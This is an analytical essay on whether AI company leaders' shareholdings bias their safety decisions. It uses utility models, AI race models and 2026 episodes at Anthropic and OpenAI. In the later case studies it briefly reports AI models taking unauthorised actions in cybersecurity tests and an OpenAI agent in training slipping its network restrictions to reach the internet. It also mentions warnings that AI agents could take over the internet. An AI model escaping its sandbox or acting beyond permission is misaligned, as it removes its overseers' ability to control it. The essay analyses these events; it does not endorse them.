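The experiments show that an interest can cause a belief, because the researchers assigned the interests at random. Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic were not assigned at random, and people who expect AI to go well are more likely to start AI companies, so founders may own shares because of their beliefs instead of the other way round. Spamann notes the same problem with studies of practising lawyers, who choose which side to work for.

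The founders' histories give this account some support. OpenAI's founders set up a non-profit in which they could own nothing. In 2016, almost five years before Anthropic existed, Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper about preventing AI accidents. The founders' shares therefore cannot explain why they originally thought AI would be powerful and dangerous, or why they wanted to work on it.

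Selection can also make a group of leaders too optimistic, even if money has biased none of them. Suppose 100 researchers honestly estimate the chance that a technology will cause a disaster. The true figure is 20%, and their estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. If only those with estimates below 10% start companies, every founder will underestimate the danger. Taking away their shares would not correct this. A company would need to give a say to people who had looked at the same evidence and decided not to join.

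But a belief that came first can still grow stronger once money depends on it. Mayraz describes a 1968 study by Knox and Inkster, who found that placing a bet made people at a racecourse more confident in the horse they had already chosen. The bettors may have wanted both to win money and to feel that they had chosen well. Similarly, Amodei's early beliefs could explain why he started Anthropic, while his shares could affect how he judges a particular model in 2026.

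An AI company could investigate this by asking its engineers for private estimates of the same model's danger. Two engineers who joined six months apart may hold stakes of very different value, largely because the share price rose between their start dates. If engineers with more valuable stakes consistently gave lower estimates, that would be some evidence that ownership affects belief, although people who joined earlier might have believed in the company more from the start.

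## Would anyone risk a disaster that would ruin them too?

Someone who wanted money only for their own comfort would be foolish to risk everything for a second $14 billion. But people might accept quite a big risk if they wanted the money for large causes, or if they thought a rival would cause the same disaster anyway. Besides, many serious disasters would leave the head of an AI company alive and rich.

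The case for not worrying about equity stakes is that self-interest should make chief executives careful, even if they care about nobody else. If AI killed everyone or wrecked the economy, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk would lose their fortunes and probably their lives. Sundar Pichai has applied similar reasoning to humanity as a whole. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that he said on a podcast that the risk was "actually pretty high", but that the higher it gets, the more likely people are to rally and prevent a catastrophe.

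### What a second $14 billion is worth

Suppose a leader has $14 billion, roughly the value of Amodei's shares in June 2026. A risky decision would either double that money or, with probability p, leave the leader with $10,000.

Economists use a number called utility to describe how much a person values an outcome. Utility usually has diminishing returns, which means that each extra dollar adds less than the one before. The leader should take the gamble if it gives more utility on average than staying at $14 billion. The highest acceptable chance of ruin, the break-even p, is:

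p = [u($28 billion) − u($14 billion)] ÷ [u($28 billion) − u($10,000)]

The top line is the utility the leader could gain. The bottom line is the difference between winning and ruin.

The answer depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer, which economists measure by relative risk aversion. At 0, utility is linear, so every dollar is worth the same. At 1, utility is logarithmic, and an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. At 2, it is worth a quarter as much.

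| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of ruin, to double $14 billion | The same, to gain 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 50% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 2.4% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 4.7% | 0.34% |
| 2 | 1 in 2.8 million | 1 in 29 million |

With logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth is worth the same. It takes about 20 doublings to get from $10,000 to $14 billion, so the leader risks 20 doublings to gain one more. With a risk aversion of 2, going from $10,000 to $20,000 matters 1.4 million times as much as going from $14 billion to $28 billion, so almost no risk of ruin is worth taking.

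The last column is closer to a real safety decision, because releasing one model on time would rarely double a company's value. The figures also depend on what ruin means. If the leader kept $1 million, the figures for doubling would rise to 6.8% with logarithmic utility and to 1 in 28,000 with a risk aversion of 2. If the leader thought death much worse than poverty, every figure would fall.

*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collected 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies. After correction for journals' tendency to publish striking results, the estimates average 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance. If AI leaders resemble the people in those studies, the objection is strong. A billionaire with typical risk aversion would not accept even a 1% chance of ruin to add 5% to their fortune.

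### Money for large causes

Someone who plans to give their money away may be much closer to the linear end, because each extra donation can help someone new. According to *Salary or startup?*, an article by the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, such a donor can often treat a guaranteed $1,000 as no better than a 1 in 10 chance of $10,000.

The article limits this to gifts that are small compared with the cause, but those pledged by Anthropic's founders are not. *Risk aversion and investment for altruists*, an online essay, makes the same exception for donors who supply much of a cause's funding. *Against much financial risk tolerance* adds that donors' fortunes often rise together. If Anthropic's share price doubles, all seven founders and thousands of employees have twice as much to give, often to the same few causes, so each extra dollar does less good.

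A bigger problem with applying linear utility to an AI catastrophe is that extinction would kill the people a donor wants to help. A donor might reasonably accept a 50% chance that their company fails, because those people would still be alive and other donors could help them. At $5,000 for each life saved, a second $14 billion would save 2.8 million lives. Someone who counted only lives would risk killing eight billion people for that only if the chance was below about 0.035%, or 1 in 2,900. A selfish leader with logarithmic utility would accept a risk of up to 4.7%. So although wanting money for good causes makes people bolder about losing it, it should make them more careful about risking extinction.

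### What society should accept

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023; journal version 2024) models how much extinction risk a whole society should accept in return for growth. A benevolent planner chooses how long to use an AI that makes everyone 10% richer each year but has a 1% chance each year of killing them all. With logarithmic utility, the planner uses it for 40 years. People become 55 times richer if they survive, and the total chance of extinction is 1 in 3. With a risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total chance of extinction is 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the planner never starts, even with logarithmic utility.

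Jones's planner accepts far more risk than the leader in the table because ordinary people have more to gain from extra money. Jones starts from average US consumption of about $40,000 a year and values a year of life at six times that. The same formulas give the highest chance of death a person should accept to double their spending for life:

| Relative risk aversion | Someone who spends $40,000 a year | Someone who spends $40 million a year |
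|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 10% | 5.1% |
| 2 | 7.7% | 0.007% |

Jones concludes that rich people should be much less willing than poor people to gamble on AI. If money were all that mattered to them, billionaires would be among the most cautious people.

But AI might also offer them much longer lives, which they can't buy now. In another version of the model, AI halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 years to 200. With a risk aversion of 2, the acceptable risk of extinction rises from 4.9% to 29%. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the way extra dollars do, so even a very rich person might take a large risk to get them.

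### Leaders who will die anyway

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes this argument much further. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human. Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could cure ageing and give them about 1,400. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy whenever:

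(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

On these assumptions, fear of death isn't clearly a reason for caution. But this version of the model compares only launching immediately with never launching, leaves out future generations, and values a 3% chance of living 1,400 years the same as a certainty of living 42. A company deciding about safety can usually also wait. Bostrom's fuller models include that option, and under many assumptions they favour developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

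How long to wait before deploying AGI depends on whose survival counts. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, waiting makes the technology safer but leaves people exposed to other dangers. Suppose each year of work cuts the chance of an AI disaster by a tenth, and humanity has a 0.1% chance each year of dying out from other causes. Humanity then has the best chance of surviving if it waits until the AI risk has fallen to about 1%.

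A selfish person also has to consider the chance of dying from something else, such as cancer or heart disease, while waiting for AI to become safer. Someone with a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which corresponds to 40 more years on average, would launch when the AI risk was still about 20%. (A healthy person in their forties has a much lower chance of dying in any one year and should be willing to wait longer.) Even people who badly want to live can therefore be less careful than humanity would want.

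### Harm that falls on other people

A leader who weighs only their own losses ignores nearly all the harm a disaster would do. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyses this for people and companies that cannot pay for all the damage they might cause. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident with $100,000 in liability the same as one with $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. They may take too little care, or take up an activity too dangerous to be worth doing at all. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

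The same applies to a hypothetical AI company worth $1 trillion whose model could cause $10 trillion of harm. A $20 billion safeguard would make the disaster one percentage point less likely.

| | Cost of the safeguard | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Society | $20 billion | $100 billion |
| The company | $20 billion | $10 billion |
| A leader who owns 1.4% | $280 million | $140 million |

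Society should want the safeguard, but neither the company nor its leader has a financial reason to pay for it. Refusing would be a sensible way for the leader to protect their own fortune.

The law can narrow this gap. Shavell shows that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing. For AI, though, courts would have to decide what proper care means for a technology that its developers don't fully understand. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* notes that parties who can't pay in full sometimes take too much care instead of too little, which can happen when safety spending uses up money they would otherwise lose in the accident.

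### Disasters that leave the leader rich

Most of the harms that safety frameworks cover would not ruin the head of the company. In a study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, 272 researchers put the chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities by 2030 at 12%, even with efforts to prevent one (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in damage.

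A disaster that killed a million people chosen at random would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of killing any particular person. If the $1 trillion company had to pay $100 billion in damages, the leader with 1.4% would lose $1.4 billion and still have $12.6 billion.

Diminishing returns from wealth protect the public much less when a disaster would still leave the leader with billions. Suppose releasing a model would raise the leader's wealth by 5%, but a disaster would reduce it by 10%. A leader who cared only about money would accept up to a 33% chance of disaster with linear utility, 32% with logarithmic utility and 30% with a risk aversion of 2. For total ruin, with the same 5% gain, the corresponding limits were 4.8%, 0.34% and 1 in 29 million.

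Real leaders might also avoid such a disaster because they could feel guilty, go to prison or lose their company. If customers left and the stake lost half its value, the risk acceptable to a leader with logarithmic utility would fall from 32% to 6.6%. That is still a very high chance of killing a million people, so protection has to come mainly from conscience and law.

### If a rival would go ahead anyway

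Amodei said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of AI going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Musk has put the risk that AI destroys humanity as high as 20%, and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) repeated both figures shortly before Anthropic's listing. Both are far above the 4.7% at which a leader with logarithmic utility should refuse to gamble for double the money. But they describe the risk from AI as a whole, including other companies' models, so a leader may think that stopping would remove very little of the danger.

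*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams building AI. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows the team down, so its score is its skill minus s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill varies randomly between 0 and μ.

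Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The two effects balance when:

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose complete safety. With μ set to 1, the chance of disaster is:

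| | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 50% | 0% |
| Five teams | 80% | 60% |

More information can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams and full enmity, that risk rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows how skilled both are. AI companies can learn a good deal about each other's skill from published test results.

Someone who owns shares in only one AI company has a financial reason to prefer its success to a rival's, so a large stake can act like higher enmity (e) in this model, even without hatred. An investor who owned an equal part of every AI company would care much less about who won.

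Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, explains why the size of a disaster may not slow a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can. Suppose, using invented figures, that the winner takes a prize worth 100, building the system costs 10, and there is a 50% chance of a disaster that costs every company 300, whoever causes it.

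- A company that goes first can expect 50 − 150 − 10, or −110.
- A company that waits while its rival goes first can expect −150.

Both results are terrible, but going first is better by 40. If the loss from the disaster were 3,000 instead of 300, the results would be −1,460 and −1,500, and going first would still be better by 40. The loss cancels out because the company suffers it either way.

This argument is weak because it assumes that the rival will certainly go ahead. If the rival might hold back too, waiting could prevent the disaster. In the example, going first is better only if the company is at least 73% sure that its rival will act. If the disaster would mean a loss of 3,000, the company has to be more than 97% sure. The worse the possible disaster, the more evidence a leader needs before saying that someone else would have caused it anyway.

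Tan also considers leaders who think their own company is safer than its rivals. If a leader believes that going first cuts the chance of disaster by ten percentage points, and a disaster would mean a loss of 300, then going first is worth another 30. This reason to race gets stronger the worse the leader expects a disaster to be, so the people most worried about AI may race the hardest. Tan finds versions of this argument in statements by Amodei, Musk and Altman, who may all sincerely believe it, though at most one of them can be running the safest company.

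*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, each company spends a larger share on speed as more companies enter. Above a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda says this is because a disaster would hit them even if they left the market (University of Chicago, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*).

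The same model gives a reason for restraint. If one company can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, because they can keep up with less hurry. A leader who says that stopping alone would achieve nothing may therefore be underestimating their own influence. Tan also cites Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that mutual restraint can be stable before a race begins if the danger outweighs the advantage of going first.

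Tan proposes making developers liable for unsafe releases, or making the winner share its gains. Shavell's problem limits liability, since no company could pay for a global catastrophe and the courts might not survive to order payment. Tan replies that the threat of liability could still deter a developer beforehand, because it can't know whether a failure would kill everyone or cause a smaller disaster that it would have to pay for.

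### Does a billionaire need more money?

One could also argue from diminishing returns that further billions mean too little to these leaders to explain their decisions. With a risk aversion of 2, a second $14 billion is worth almost nothing to someone who already has the first. If they still take serious risks, they must want something else, such as beating a rival, a place in history or the success of their mission. Altman, for example, owns almost no OpenAI shares and says there is nothing more he wants to buy, yet he runs one of the fastest companies in the race.

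This reply is probably right about private spending, but money also buys things that don't lose their value so quickly. A higher share price lets a company raise more money for computing power and gives its founders more influence.

Founders may also care less about risk than most people. In a study of venture-backed startups by Hall and Woodward, cited by 80,000 Hours, the founding team's shares were worth $9.2 million on average when the company was sold or failed, but most of the money went to a few big winners. Someone with a risk aversion of 1 would have valued that gamble at only $2.0 million, and someone with a risk aversion of 2 at $0.9 million. People who start companies anyway may be unusually willing to gamble, or may want something besides money.

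A chief executive's desire to beat a rival may be even more dangerous than a desire for money, because only one company can be first, whereas a person can have enough money.

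## Have the leaders' stakes visibly affected their decisions?

No public evidence shows that an AI leader's shares changed a safety decision. Some decisions at OpenAI and Anthropic are what one would expect from people protecting their wealth, and others are the opposite. Nearly all of them have another plausible explanation.

In several of these cases, a biased leader and an unbiased one might well have done the same thing.

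| Decision | Money at stake | Someone biased by shares would | Someone unbiased would |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023: OpenAI's staff demand Altman's return | A sale of staff shares at an $86 billion valuation | Demand his return to save the sale | Perhaps do the same, because the board explained so little |
| February 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone | Nearly $6 billion for each founder | Drop it before it becomes expensive | Keep it, or replace it with something equally firm |
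| August and September 2026: OpenAI pauses training | Nearly $30 billion for Brockman, almost nothing for Altman | Find reasons to continue | Pause until the safeguards work |
| September 2026: Altman rules out a listing that year | A company worth perhaps $1 trillion | List in a strong market and wait in a weak one | Wait if a listing would make safety decisions harder |
| September to November 2026: Amodei calls for a slowdown | $14 billion before the listing, $20 billion at the listing price | Stay silent, or ask for rules that hurt rivals more | Ask for rules that also bind Anthropic |
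| October 2026: Anthropic describes its plans to investors | A listing that raised $119.5 billion | Play down what safety might cost | State plainly what a long delay might cost |

### The staff who brought Altman back

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned and the board resigned. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at about three times OpenAI's valuation at the start of the year, and the sale would probably have failed if the company had collapsed. Altman returned, and the sale went ahead a few months later.

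Money can't fully explain why OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. The company had roughly doubled its staff that year, so many of those who signed the letter were presumably recent hires with little equity to sell. The board had given them almost no reasons for the dismissal, and the threat carried little risk because Microsoft had offered them all jobs.

It is also unclear whether Altman's dismissal was a dispute about safety. WilmerHale, the law firm that reviewed it for OpenAI, concluded that it did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Altman had no shares to sell either. The crisis is better evidence of the power of staff who own shares. The outside directors who dismissed Altman owned none, and the staff, many of whom did, forced them to reverse their decision. A board without a financial interest may find it just as hard to enforce a safety decision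 that its staff oppose.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to stop training more capable models if it could not make them safe. The version it adopted in February 2026 removed that unilateral commitment. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals* (2026) reported that Anthropic would now delay a dangerous model only while it believed it had a "significant lead" over its competitors. Anthropic has much less obligation to wait if it is level with its rivals, and it judges for itself whether it is ahead.

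Anthropic had just raised $30 billion at a valuation of about $380 billion, according to Coinlive. On 1 June, a little over three months after the change, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing. A promise to stop work on its main product would have worried investors, so the timing fits the suspicion that money influenced the change.

Anthropic argued that stopping alone would not help if less careful developers carried on, and could even make the world less safe. Many people with no shares believe this too. But accepting the argument also frees the company from a promise that might have cost it a lot of money, so shareholders should check it with extra care.

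Critics disagree about whether the change marked a decline in safety at Anthropic. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thinks Anthropic's safety work always fell short and that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. If she is right, the founders' growing wealth did not change their priorities. SaferAI, which rates developers' safety practices, saw a decline and cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9.

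The new policy added regular Risk Reports and outside reviews, which require the company to explain itself but not to stop. As written, the change is closer to the table's prediction for a biased leader. Anthropic's later conduct is more reassuring. After its models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, it paused some higher-risk training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams temporarily stopped developing new features.

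Anthropic did not disclose this training pause until 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts that in mid-August the company said its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. The two statements are compatible, since the earlier one concerned the models' capabilities and the later one concerned weaknesses in testing. But if Anthropic had paused mainly to impress investors, it probably would have mentioned the pause sooner.

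### What Anthropic told its investors

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus, compared with 38 of the more than 250 in SpaceX's (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported, and of models that develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place.

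These warnings are weak evidence of candour, because companies have to disclose risks and can be sued for omitting them. Even a leader who cared only about the share price would have included them. The prospectus is better evidence of what Anthropic would give up for safety, and Mowshowitz thinks it understates both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices to avoid it. He also reads self-improving AI as the core of the business plan, which would mean that Anthropic is asking investors to fund the development it considers most dangerous.

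Lawyers may have influenced the wording more than the founders' shares did. If Anthropic had promised long delays and then not delayed, investors could have sued it for misleading them. Still, it had legal room to be bolder because it is a public benefit corporation, as Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) explains on its cover.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cited the February policy change. They counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker.

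The accusation that Anthropic is racing has some support. METR found that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). That is close to one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, which concerns AI research running at twice its normal rate, although last year's rate may not be the normal one. Anthropic's leaders have billions of dollars at stake in whether the company is judged to have crossed this threshold.

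But most of the signatories had no way of knowing why Anthropic's leaders were racing. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, was better placed to judge. When he resigned in September, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), he described Anthropic's staff as understanding the risks but "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible. Owning shares could make that belief more comfortable to hold, but he did not claim that it had.

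Amodei addressed the criticism indirectly on the day of the listing. He called the conflict between safety and progress one of the "central tensions at the heart of the company" and promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Eleven days later, Anthropic delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals to do the same, going further than Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus had suggested.

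### OpenAI pauses twice

OpenAI was the first leading developer to pause. On 7 August 2026 it told Axios that it would slow development of its model Astra, which might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in its latest models' reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it did this to keep its safeguards ahead of its models' abilities, and described "great cost and delays" to research.

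The second pause was broader. On 20 September, an AI agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system again, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause ended on 1 October.

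Altman promised in August that OpenAI would "act unilaterally" while the industry worked out shared standards (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). This is roughly how one would hope a leader with no shares would behave. Six months earlier, Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to act unilaterally.

But several other pressures also pushed OpenAI toward a pause. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety framework had already committed it to pausing development of a model at the Critical level. OpenAI had also recently lost its head of safety systems and several other people who worked on safety, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more researchers would have left without a pause. Computing power was also short. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui,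 2026) reported that demand for Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. Pausing a training run can free machines for paying customers.

OpenAI also released Astra by early September (Fortune, 2026), so customers waited only a few weeks. Both pauses followed failures of OpenAI's own controls. A more careful company might have had less to fix, so counting pauses is a poor way to compare two leaders' caution.

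Brockman had shares worth nearly $30 billion when OpenAI paused, but the case is harder to interpret because nobody outside the company knows what he advised. The pauses show that his shares did not prevent the company from being cautious, at least when the interruption was short.

### A listing that could wait

On 11 September, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. "Given everything happening with safety, right now would be an ill-advised moment," he said in an interview (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). He added that OpenAI had to be able to make decisions that were not obviously in its shareholders' interest.

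Staying private plausibly helps with that, because a private company has no daily share price to fall when it announces a pause. OpenAI paused again nine days after the interview. But staying private also meant that its staff and investors had to wait longer for an easy way to sell their shares.

But OpenAI had been leaning towards a delay since June, according to a *New York Times* report that Ma cites, and safety was apparently not the main reason then. SpaceX's shares had jumped after its listing and then tumbled, and markets were nervous about the war with Iran. A leader who cared only about money might also have waited for a better price. Waiting does not seem to have cost OpenAI's owners much on paper, since the company was expected to list at about $1 trillion and by November was raising money privately at $1.25 trillion.

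Altman has almost no shares to sell, so he gave up little himself by waiting. The decision is therefore a poor test of whether he would sacrifice money for safety, but it illustrates one advantage of a leader without shares. An owner with $30 billion tied up in a private company would have had a much stronger reason to want the listing.

### Amodei asks everyone to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to help create a way to slow AI development if necessary. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei and two of his co-founders signed it. Nearly half of the signatories worked at Anthropic, which was about to go public, and most of them presumably had shares or options in the company.

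On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing that developers must increase their models' capabilities more slowly, Ma reported. He promised to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access inside Anthropic, whether or not other companies did the same. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed binding rules for leading developers. Companies would have to assess risks and accept outside testing, and the government could block dangerous training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause.

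Amodei publicly asked for limits on his company's product weeks before a listing that would set the price of his shares, which got their value from that product. At first sight, this is strong evidence against bias. He also warned that within six to twelve months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the entire internet, as Ortutay reported.

Yet such warnings may not have hurt the share price. They imply that Anthropic's technology is extraordinarily powerful, which appeals to investors. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* raises the possibility that the market would value the company more highly because of its safety approach. METR's finding that development had doubled in speed could have both alarmed the public and pleased investors.

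David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. The argument depends on fixed costs. If the tests and reports cost every developer $500 million a year (an invented figure), they would take half the revenue of a start-up that earned $1 billion, but less than 1% of Anthropic's. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. A start-up's investors might reasonably decide not to compete.

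Amodei's plan only partly fits this charge. Its rules are aimed at leading developers, so they would not affect a small company until it came close to the frontier. A waiting period also hurts the company with the strongest model most, because others can catch up while it waits. And someone who wanted only to keep out start-ups would not need to give the government power to block their own training runs.

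Amodei had faced similar criticism before. In an earlier statement for Anthropic, he promised to "stand up for the policies we believe are right". He may well be sincere, but that would not settle whether a rule is good, because a rule can both make AI safer and protect Anthropic from competition.

His rivals' reactions don't settle the question either. Altman and Musk both backed the call for a slowdown, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). Altman owns almost none of his company, while Musk owns a larger share of his than any other leader, so support for a slowdown evidently does not depend on the size of a stake. However, all three men run established AI companies, which fits the charge of protecting incumbents. A slowdown among the leading companies could also give Musk's xAI time to catch up.

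### Are the largest owners the least careful?

If ownership drove these decisions, Altman should be the most cautious leader and Musk the least. Published safety ratings allow a rough test. For its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, asked a panel of experts to grade AI developers. It also counted how many of each company's current staff had signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it could be built safely and with public support.

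| Company | Leader's stake at about that time | Overall safety grade | Staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman: none directly | C+ | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | Pichai: well under 1% of Alphabet | C | 5 |
| Anthropic | Amodei: between 1% and 2% | C+ | 6 |
| Meta | Zuckerberg: about 13% | D | None |
| xAI | Musk: about 49%, by Forbes's estimate | D | None |

The two companies whose leaders own the most have the worst grades, and none of their staff signed. This fits the theory, but if grades had nothing to do with ownership, those two would still have the worst grades one time in ten.

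The theory fits the highest-scoring companies less well. OpenAI did not outscore Anthropic, even though Altman has no shares in OpenAI and Amodei had billions of dollars at stake. OpenAI's investors and staff do own shares. After Anthropic changed its policy in February, SaferAI rated it "weak", the same category as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of the five companies' leaders, including Altman, signed the superintelligence statement. OpenAI has also removed the word "safely" from the mission in its tax filings. According to Coinlive, Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation said that such changes reflect companies' wish to show investors and policymakers that safety concerns will not make them retreat from economic competition.

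Musk and Zuckerberg differ from the others in more than wealth, since nobody can vote them out. Their companies were behind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google when the panel graded them, so they may have had fewer dangerous models to manage. OpenAI and Anthropic began with safety as part of their stated purpose and attracted researchers who cared about it. The grades also depend partly on what companies publish, and a company can publish little and still be careful.

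With so few companies, statistics cannot separate these causes. An analyst who scored each company on ownership, voting control, technical position and founding mission could almost always find weights for the four scores that matched all five grades exactly, and could do the same if the grades were reversed.

Following one leader over time removes some of these differences. Amodei's stake grew from nearly $6 billion in February 2026 to about $29 billion in early December. He dropped a commitment to pause when his stake was smallest, then called for a slowdown and delayed a model after it had grown much larger, which is the opposite of what we would expect if more money made him less careful. But his company's models also became much more dangerous over those months, which may have made him more careful, and he might have been more careful still with a smaller stake.

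Each case changes the odds of bias only slightly. Suppose a biased leader would have dropped Anthropic's promise 80% of the time and an unbiased one 60% of the time (again, invented figures). Someone who had put the chance of bias at 50% should then raise it to 57%. An equally strong case against bias, such as the November delay, would bring it back to 50%. The cases are also not independent. The July break-in, the staff letter and the expected listings influenced most of what happened between August and November, so counting each decision separately would exaggerate the evidence.

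Most known cases are also ones that companies chose to announce or that staff took to the press. A critique discussed in *What could be more topical on the EAF* alleges that Anthropic used severance agreements that barred departing staff from criticising it, and dropped them only after the public condemned OpenAI for a similar practice. Such agreements can silence the most useful witnesses. And if a leader persuades a colleague to drop a warning and the model then causes no harm, outsiders may never learn about the decision.
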